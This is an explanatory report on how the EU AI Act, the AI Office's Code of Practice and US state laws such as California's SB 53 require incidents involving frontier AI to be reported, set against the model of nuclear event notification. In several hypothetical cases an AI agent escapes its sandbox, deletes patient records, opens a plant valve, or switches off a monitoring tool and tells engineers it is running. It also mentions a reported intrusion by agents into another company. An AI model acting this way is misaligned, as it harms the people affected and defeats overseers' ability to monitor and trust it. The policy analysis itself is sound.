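# Reporting serious AI incidents on the model of nuclear event notification

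## What incident reporting is for and how nuclear power came to it

Incident reporting means telling an outside body, usually a government agency, that something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong in the use of a technology. Airlines, hospitals, railways, drug makers and nuclear power stations all do it, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes by choice. The European Union and several US states now also require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to report certain incidents to government, and some proposals would have governments notify one another as well. These proposals draw on the example of nuclear power, where plants report to a regulator, countries notify one another under a treaty, and events are rated from 0 to 7 to show the public how serious they were.

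Reporting systems differ in who reports and whether they must. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) distinguishes mandatory reporting, which regulations require of organisations, from voluntary reporting by people in the field and citizen reporting by journalists, watchdogs and the public. The new AI laws create mandatory reporting duties. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary systems in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

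Reports also differ in purpose, though less obviously. The four purposes are alerting those who must respond, holding the operator to account, learning from failures, and telling the public how bad an event is.

### Four purposes, one bad night

Suppose that a storm cuts a nuclear power station off from the electricity grid. The reactor shuts down automatically, as it should, but it still needs cooling, and the cooling pumps need electricity. Only one of the station's two emergency diesel generators starts. It powers the pumps for ten minutes until the grid comes back, and no radiation is released and nobody is hurt. Two weeks later, engineers trace the failure to a relay that thirty other stations have also bought. They also find that a technician had signed for a test of the relay that he never carried out.

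While the station is running on one generator, the plant needs to tell the people who could do something about it, namely the regulator's duty officer and, if matters get worse, the local authorities who would order an evacuation. They need to know within minutes or hours what has happened and whether it is getting better or worse. They don't need to know the cause, which nobody has established yet. A prompt notice sent at this stage is called an event notification, and it is acceptable for it to turn out wrong. According to the *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), plant staff who are unsure whether an event meets the reporting criteria will generally report it, and the plant can telephone later to withdraw the notice.

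Whether anyone broke a rule is a separate question that can be settled later. To show that the technician skipped the test and that his managers let him, an inspector needs the maintenance log, interviews and the company's response to the charge. This may take months. The findings go to officials who can fine the company or suspend its licence, so they must name the people responsible and withstand challenge.

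Operators of the thirty other stations need to know the relay's make and model, how it failed and how to remedy the fault, but they need to know very little about the technician. The report should reach them in time to replace their own relays before the next storm, but only once the engineers can offer more than a guess. A few weeks is about right. People who live near the station want to know by the next day whether to worry. They need a short assessment on a familiar scale that distinguishes a lesser incident from a catastrophe.

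These jobs can conflict. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, and concluded that learning and accountability often call for opposite designs, so systems that serve both are rare. For example, people will not report to a voluntary scheme that sends reports straight to a regulator if they expect fines. If the technician's admission goes to a prosecutor, he has good reason to keep quiet, and if he does, the faulty relays stay in thirty stations. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers who want both goals may have to build a separate system for each.

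Nuclear power does not fit that conclusion neatly. US plants must write detailed reports for learning and send them to the NRC, which also enforces the rules. This probably works partly because reporting is compulsory, so a plant that hides an event commits a second offence. The objection about fines is strongest where reporting is voluntary.

Writers on AI have not always considered all four jobs. Wei and Heim list only learning and accountability as policy goals. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Tommy Shaffer Shane offers the UK government three main uses for incident reports: monitoring how AI causes risks in practice, coordinating a fast response to major incidents and then investigating their causes, and picking up early warnings of larger harms. These uses cover alerting and learning. Neither list includes telling the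 public how bad an event was, which nuclear authorities treat as a separate task.

### The nuclear arrangements in outline

A US plant must report to its regulator by telephone and later in writing. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations) requires the call within one hour after the plant declares an emergency, and within one, four or eight hours for listed lesser events. The storm night falls under the four-hour limit because the protection system shut down a running reactor. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* allows 60 days from discovery for the written report, which must give the cause of each failure (if known), the maker and model of each failed component, the steps planned to prevent a repeat, and any similar earlier events at the same plant. According to the NRC manual, the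 call lets the agency act at once or answer public concern, while the written report is used for engineering studies, trend analysis and the search for precursors of accidents. The vast majority of reports never set off an emergency response.

States' duty to notify each other comes from the Early Notification Convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). If an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, the state concerned must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, and the states that may be affected. The duty applies only when the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country, so it would not cover the storm night.

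States voluntarily use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to rate events for the public. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against using a rating to trigger emergency action. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) explains that responders act ahead of events to protect people, whereas officials rate an event afterwards. The agency also keeps learning from events separate from alerting others to them, and its safety guide on learning, *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, excludes notification under the Convention.

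Three accidents shaped nuclear event reporting. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A similar event had occurred at another US plant, but the warning from it had not reached Three Mile Island's operators. The current US rules on calls and written reports both date back to 1983. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. The IAEA had already drawn up guidelines on reportable events and on exchanging information about releases that cross borders, but they were not binding. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted the Convention. INES followed in 1990, also in the aftermath of Chernobyl, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan raised questions about the scale, and the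 IAEA's 2014 guidance included advice on rating a severe accident that is still unfolding.

### What counts as an incident

In everyday speech, an accident is an unintended event that does serious harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. "Incident" commonly covers both. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the untested relay in the weeks before the storm. A precursor is an event that forms part of a possible path to a severe accident, and so shows how one could happen. The storm night was both a near miss and a precursor, because if one more generator had failed, the station would have had no power for its pumps.

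Official definitions differ from this usage and from each other. The IAEA's safety glossary defines an accident as any unintended event whose actual or potential consequences are not negligible for safety, so an accident need not have hurt anyone. Its term "incident" is broader and includes near misses, precursors and deliberate acts. The NRC's *Event scale* explains that INES classes only events at levels 4 to 7 as accidents. The IAEA concedes that the mismatch could confuse journalists and the public.

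The vocabulary for AI is no more settled. *Name it to tame it* presents definitions that an OECD expert group worked on for over 18 months. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Wei and Heim instead use "hazard" for a condition of the system, and count near misses as incidents. An AI version of the storm night would therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definitions and an incident under Wei and Heim's. Which events companies must report under a law on AI incidents depends on how that law defines "incident".

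The most important part of such a definition is the trigger, the fact that creates the duty to report. A harm trigger applies only once injury, damage or another listed harm has occurred. A condition trigger applies when a safeguard fails or a listed condition arises, whether or not anyone is hurt. Most of the triggers in the US rules on calls are condition triggers. For instance, a plant must call within eight hours of an event that seriously degrades its main safety barriers, or of discovering a condition that could have stopped its systems from shutting down the reactor, removing heat or containing radioactivity. A few are closer to harm triggers, such as taking a contaminated person to an outside hospital.

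Condition triggers bring in information while there is still time to use it, but they also produce many more reports, because safeguards fail far more often than people get hurt. Most of those failures lead to no harm. The US rule limits the number of reports in part by exempting the failure of a single component where a working duplicate could have done the job. Even so, the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended the rules to cut reports of events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned to end all the non-emergency calls. In response, the NRC recommended removing six of the requirements, clarifying its guidance on two and leaving the rest unchanged.

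### Frontier models, agents and sandboxes

The AI laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software, because its developer has trained it on a wide range of text and other data. A company that trains frontier models is a frontier developer. The US state laws define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

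An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, browsing the web or sending messages. It works through many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Unlike a chatbot's bad advice, an agent's mistake can take effect without anyone acting on it, sometimes on machines whose owners have no dealings with the developer.

Before releasing a model, developers test what it will do when it can take actions, usually in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from real systems. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the containment building around a reactor. If an agent gets out of its sandbox, a safeguard has failed even if the agent does no damage, but a developer required to report only harm would not have to report the escape.

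Developers also use new models inside the company before release, to write code or run experiments, and some models never reach the public. Outsiders cannot see this internal use. According to Dixon and Frase, volunteers built the AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, from press coverage that members of the public sent in, and it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents in September 2023. An event inside a developer's own systems enters such a collection only if somebody talks to a journalist, so the developer's report to government may be the only account outsiders get.

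The nuclear arrangements took shape after serious accidents. Rules could instead develop by incremental ratcheting, where each incident tightens them a little and nobody undoes the tightening. It is unclear whether reports of AI incidents could have that effect without a catastrophe first. It is also unclear whether the tightening would last, since in July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to loosen its own requirements for reactors across almost every stage of a plant's life.

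## The EU duty to report serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains two reporting duties that share a definition of "serious incident". Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These providers are companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or running a water supply. Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises those models.

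Under Article 3(49), a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system counts as serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four harms: death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to report therefore depends on harm having occurred. Software could misclassify patients for a month, and its provider would not have to report this to anyone until one of the four harms followed.

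The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft eight weeks late and took comments until November. The final version was to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' client briefing, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* still had blanks where examples should go, so its wording could change. It explains the definition of a serious incident harm by harm, and the interpretations below come from it.

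### What a provider would have to show for each harm

The threshold for serious harm to health is fairly low. The Commission counts any condition that causes or prolongs a hospital stay, temporary impairment of a bodily function, and psychological illness severe enough to interfere with daily life. Medical records will usually show whether the harm occurred.

The threshold for critical infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. A disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives or destroys key infrastructure. Signs that it is irreversible, for the European Commission, would include physical infrastructure that needs rebuilding, contaminated water or soil, a substation that would take years to replace, or essential records that nobody can reconstruct. An engineer would therefore have to assess what it would take to restore the service.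 A six-hour regional blackout caused by an AI system would probably not count as irreversible if operators could simply switch the power back on, although a death during it could still be reportable.

Article 3(49)(c), on fundamental rights, is the only item on the list without the word "serious". Read literally, it would make every breach of discrimination or privacy law reportable. The Commission's draft proposes a narrower reading that covers only infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. To show such an infringement, a provider needs figures from many decisions and a legal judgement that the pattern breaks the law. The draft is not quite consistent, since its examples of indirect harm include a single person refused a loan after a wrong credit score.

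Damage to property is serious when the property can no longer serve its purpose. Cost is not decisive, but the draft asks for damage above 5% of the purchase price and also gives weight to cultural value and people's livelihoods. A repair estimate would be the obvious evidence. For environmental damage, the Commission draws on EU environmental crime law, which considers the original condition of the site and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage. Assessing these requires a survey and an earlier record of the site for comparison.

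### "Directly or indirectly"

These words cover harms that a malfunction causes through someone else's decision. The test in the European Commission's draft is whether the harm would have happened without the malfunction. If software misreads a scan and a patient is harmed because a doctor relied on the result, the provider must report a serious incident even though the doctor chose the treatment. Latham & Watkins took such examples as a sign that the Commission wants the duty to be broad.

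According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Judging likelihood still takes evidence that the provider may not hold. The provider needs to know what the software displayed, whether the doctor looked at it and what she would otherwise have done, and much of that information is in the hospital's files.

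The draft also limits what counts as indirect causation. It includes harm from the intended use of a system and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, but excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. Providers and regulators could disagree about which errors are unexpected. For example, a provider might blame harm on a doctor who trusted the software too much, while a regulator might argue that the provider should have foreseen this.

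### High-risk systems and the postponement

Under Article 73, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The market surveillance authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, and must tell the Commission about every serious incident. Companies and public bodies that use a system must inform its provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours.

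Some incidents are reported to other regulators instead. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, Article 73 covers only its breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft applies this limit to all AI that helps run electricity, water, gas or road traffic, because the cybersecurity directive NIS2 already makes operators in those sectors report significant incidents. The operator would then report the disruption, but an AI vendor outside NIS2 might report nothing, even though it probably knows more about the fault.

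NIS2 sets stricter deadlines than the AI Act. An operator must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. Unlike the AI Act, NIS2 also requires reports of some near misses, because operators must report incidents that were capable of causing severe disruption even if they did not.

So far Article 73 has had little or nothing to apply to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. For listed uses such as hiring, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The recitals attribute the delay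 to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

The Omnibus did not mention Article 73 in this postponement. The article is in a different chapter and, read literally, has applied since 2 August 2026. But a duty on providers of high-risk systems can hardly bind anyone while the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are not in force. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market when those rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. If a private employer goes on using a hiring tool launched in 2026, the tool's provider might therefore never have to report under Article 73.

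### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The EU has not given developers of general-purpose models a similar delay. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 to models "with systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* explains this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market because of their reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also tell national authorities "as appropriate".

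The definition does not quite fit this duty, because Article 3(49) concerns a malfunctioning AI system, a finished product, whereas Article 55 concerns the model underneath it. The European Commission acknowledged the mismatch in its draft and referred developers to separate guidelines and a code of practice. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, which reproduces the Act's own explanation, refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Development seems to include testing inside the company, although IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act exempts models used for research before they reach the market.

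The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies how many days "without undue delay" allows. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies may choose to sign it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code with Chinese and US rules and highlights its graduated time limits, most of which match those in Article 73.

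| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that also breaks EU law across several member states | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
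| Updates | Complete report after an incomplete one, no fixed date | Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final report | No fixed date | Within 60 days of resolution |

These deadlines are outer limits, and Article 73 requires the report immediately once the provider sees a likely link. Even so, they are long compared with the one to eight hours that a US nuclear plant has for its first call. A report that arrives two days later is too late for organising an emergency response, and the Commission does not seem to expect reports to serve that purpose. The "early warning system" in its draft guidance is meant to spot harmful patterns and important risks early. The Code's 60 days run from the incident's resolution, not from its discovery as in the US nuclear rule, so there is no fixed date for the end of reporting if an incident remains unresolved. The updates every four weeks partly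 make up for this.

The Code's main addition is a five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches. A breach is not in itself one of the four harms in Article 3(49). If an intruder copies files and damages nothing, the Code sets a deadline for an event that may not be a serious incident under the Act. A cautious developer would report it, but one that wanted to stay silent could argue that the event was not a serious incident.

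The periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, which could reward a developer for not looking for incidents. The Code tries to prevent this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must watch press coverage, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users, companies that build on their models and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. These channels matter because a model's developer is often two or three companies removed from the person harmed.

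### Who is bound, and what a report contains

Only signatories have accepted the Code's deadlines, but the European Commission counts most of the relevant developers among them. Article 55 still requires other developers to report serious incidents and to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Such a developer could in theory defend a three-week limit for every kind of harm, but the AI Office would presumably ask why it needed more time than the Code allows.

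Signing a code does not guarantee that a developer complies with the Act. The European Union's Digital Omnibus says the codes have "limited legal effect" and confirms that they create no presumption of conformity, though developers may rely on an adequate code to show how they meet their duties. A signatory that reports a death on day twelve has missed a voluntary deadline, but the Commission would have to find that the delay was "undue" under the Act itself before fining it.

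The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields correspond to the information that the Code requires. As the Future of Life Institute lists it, this includes:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and the people affected
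- the chain of events and the model's part in it
- what the developer has done in response
- an analysis of the root cause.

Much of this resembles the written report that a US nuclear plant submits. To learn from a report, readers most need to know the root cause, which a developer is unlikely to know within two days. This is one reason to allow several reports on one incident.

The Commission also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Zhang and colleagues expect this principle to encourage companies to share information quickly. It probably also reassures companies' lawyers, who would otherwise worry that reporting would look like a confession. But it does not give companies immunity, because an honest account of the root cause may describe negligence that the Act allows the Commission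 to punish, and the report goes to the office that enforces the rules. Article 55 protects trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports, so the public may learn little from them.

### An invented case, from first call to final report

Suppose a hospital group in Portugal uses an AI agent to tidy its file storage. The agent runs on a general-purpose model whose developer has signed the Code. On Saturday 27 February 2027, the agent deletes the group's patient records. Staff notice on Sunday and phone the developer on the morning of Monday 1 March. The developer's time limit for reporting the incident starts with that call.

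Nobody knows yet whether the backups work. If they don't, the loss may be an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, because the Commission's draft gives unrecoverable patient data as an example. Such a disruption must be reported within two days, in this case by Wednesday 3 March. The draft advises providers of high-risk systems to send an initial report when they cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible, and the model's developer sensibly does the same. Its report identifies the model, gives the hospital's account of the weekend and explains that the developer has blocked the agent from deleting files, but leaves the cause open.

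On Wednesday 10 March the hospital calls again. A patient has died after a nurse gave her a drug she was allergic to, and the only note of the allergy was in the deleted records. The developer has to ask whether she would have lived if the agent had not deleted them. She probably would have, so the model indirectly led to her death, and the developer has ten days, until Saturday 20 March, to report it.

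The backups turn out to be corrupt, so the hospital starts rebuilding the records from paper. Meanwhile, the developer must send the AI Office updates by 31 March and 28 April. The hospital finishes on 10 May, and by then the developer has changed the agent to ask a person before deleting anything. If that resolves the incident, the developer must submit the final report, with the root cause, by 9 July, 130 days after the first call.

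If NIS2 covers the hospital group, the group also had to warn the national authority within 24 hours of noticing the loss on Sunday, well before the developer's first report was due. If the backups had worked on Monday afternoon and no patient had come to harm, the developer would probably not have had to report to the AI Office, even though the agent would have made the same mistake.

### Enforcement since August 2026

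The Commission could not penalise a developer for failing to report during the first year, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act, refused the Commission information or access to a model, supplied misleading answers, or ignored an order to reduce a risk. When it sets the amount, the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made in a code of practice.

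The power to examine a model may be more useful than the fines, because it lets the Commission check a developer's account of an incident. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request the same access as the developer's own employees, including access to the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what they were testing. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds, on first examination, a breach of the Act. A fine takes longer, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

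The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's role to some high-risk systems. When one company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider will generally report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The main exceptions include infrastructure systems and regulated products. For the systems it supervises, the European Union gave the office power to inspect premises, question staff and fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, which would include a failure to report.

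The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", its regular discussions with developers about how they manage risk, as its "first tool of choice". It reserves its formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough. It is therefore more likely to question a developer that files a late report than to fine it, at least the first time.

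## The US state duty to report critical safety incidents

Congress has passed no law requiring AI developers to report incidents, so the binding duties in the United States come from the states. California acted first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have copied much of it in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All three states require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents".

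California's "critical safety incident" is a narrower term than the EU's "serious incident". A misread scan that leads to a patient's death may be reportable in the EU but not in California, whose definition does not cover ordinary malfunctions, even fatal ones.

### The four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events.

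| Event | Harm that must already have happened |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Harm to people or property |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None |

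A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion.

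It is unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialised". Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, and three people die. On a strict reading, the catastrophe never happened, so the developer has nothing to report. On a looser reading, the three deaths are harm from a catastrophic risk, so the developer must report the incident. The Act requires courts to construe it liberally, which favours the looser reading.

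Published summaries disagree about when the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident, perhaps because SB 53 contains two definitions. The chapter on reporting counts theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The chapter protecting employees who raise concerns also counts theft that results in property damage. Only the first definition determines what a developer must report. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, California would not require a report, whereas the EU's Code of Practice sets a deadline for one. SB 53 does not define "loss of control".

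Deception is the only condition trigger on the list, and the Act restricts it in three ways. The model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. It must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes that judgement first. If an agent switches off a monitoring tool to finish a job faster and then tells the engineers that the tool is running, the engineers would have to decide whether this makes a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties materially more likely, and many would probably decide that it does not. An agent that escapes its sandbox without deceiving anyone or causing injury is not reportable.

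Legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections, limiting some kinds of incident to those "that actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the last weeks of the session. This change has already had consequences, since California officials said that the 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

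### Who has to report

The duty falls on every frontier developer. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run it intends to take past that threshold.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have further duties, such as publishing a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, though they face no fine if they don't. The news site CalMatters reported critics' complaint that the law only targets large developers, which is not quite right for incident reports.

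The duty covers only incidents involving a developer's frontier models, meaning those above the computing threshold. If a company uses better data or a more efficient method to build a very capable model below the threshold, it need not report an incident involving that model, even if its other models are above the threshold. The Act only encourages the company to report it.

Legislators expected the definitions to become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft let the state Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The legislature removed that power, so any correction now requires a new law.

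### Deadlines, recipients and contents

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it to a law enforcement or public safety agency suited to the incident. The Act lets the developer choose the agency, which need not be Cal OES.

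Suppose that on 3 March 2027 a developer discovers that it has lost control of an agent at a chemical plant and the agent has opened a valve, burning a worker. If the agent could open more valves, the developer must warn an authority such as the county fire department by 4 March. Either way, it must report the incident to Cal OES by 18 March.

The 24-hour rule applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. If the developer sees the agent heading for the valves an hour before anyone is hurt, SB 53 does not yet require it to notify anyone, unless the agent has also deceived the developer in the way the Act describes. Any sensible company would do so anyway, and other laws may require it to. But the rule will rarely produce a warning before the first injury, when it would help most.

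The report itself can be very short. Cal OES's form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Unlike a nuclear plant's written report, the developer's report need not give the cause, the remedy or any similar earlier events. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Christopher LaRoche points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that all three states' laws require a report but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. In practice, Cal OES may receive a few paragraphs and have little to check them against.

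Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs them and developers to the same confidential portal. A hospital or utility harmed by an AI agent can therefore notify the state even if the developer does not. Cal OES must review every developer's report, but it can choose whether to review one from the public.

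Besides reporting incidents, large developers must use the portal to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set themselves. One of the risks they have to manage is that a model might get round the company's oversight. The state could learn from these summaries about models that nobody outside the developer has seen, before anything goes wrong. How useful the summaries are depends on what the developer chose to assess and how much of the assessment it includes. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

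### What happens to a report

Very few people will see the incident reports that Cal OES receives. California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request documents from state agencies, but SB 53 exempts these reports and the summaries of internal risk. The legislature reasoned that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 does not list other developers as recipients, so if one company reports that its agents can disable a common monitoring tool, Cal OES has no express way to send the report to competitors that use it.

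The public will instead get an annual summary, which Cal OES must produce and send to the governor and the legislature from 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents that the agency has reviewed, so readers will not learn which models were involved, as CalMatters noted. So few companies train frontier models that even an anonymised description of an unusual incident could identify the developer. If Cal OES removes details to prevent this, the summary may contain little more than the number of incidents.

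A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe the violation is. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. According to the committee's analysis, the maximum was $10 million before the late amendments. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large, and the EU's maximum fine is far higher.

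A reporting law with small fines can still be useful, because a company that hid an injury would also risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation if someone found out. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the expert report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they receive.

### Choices left to the implementing agencies

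In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of these practical questions. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want this to produce evidence that later laws can draw on.

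They single out three early choices that will affect how California manages AI risk for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the companies' safety frameworks should be, and how the state should triage information about incidents.

Triage matters most in incident reporting. SB 53 sets no deadline for reviewing a report and requires no action afterwards. A portal open to everyone may receive complaints about a chatbot's tax advice alongside an engineer's account of an agent that disabled its own monitoring. Cal OES needs staff who can quickly tell which reports warrant a call to the developer that night. They also need to know what to do next, because the Act's reporting section gives Cal OES no power to order a fix or demand a developer's logs.

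A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it can be fined for not following that framework. How much this binds the developer depends on how specific the framework is. A promise only to "respond appropriately" commits a company to almost nothing. If a company promises to investigate every escape from a sandbox within a week, the Attorney General can enforce that promise, even though SB 53 does not require the company to report the escape.

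Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the study's writers has since joined Cal OES, so some of its advice may reach the people who apply the law. Another has joined Anthropic, which readers may want to bear in mind. The state government seems to share the concern about information, since it recommended expanded incident reporting in the same month (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

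### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, repeals the earlier text and replaces it with one much closer to California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws.

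| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the usual report | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
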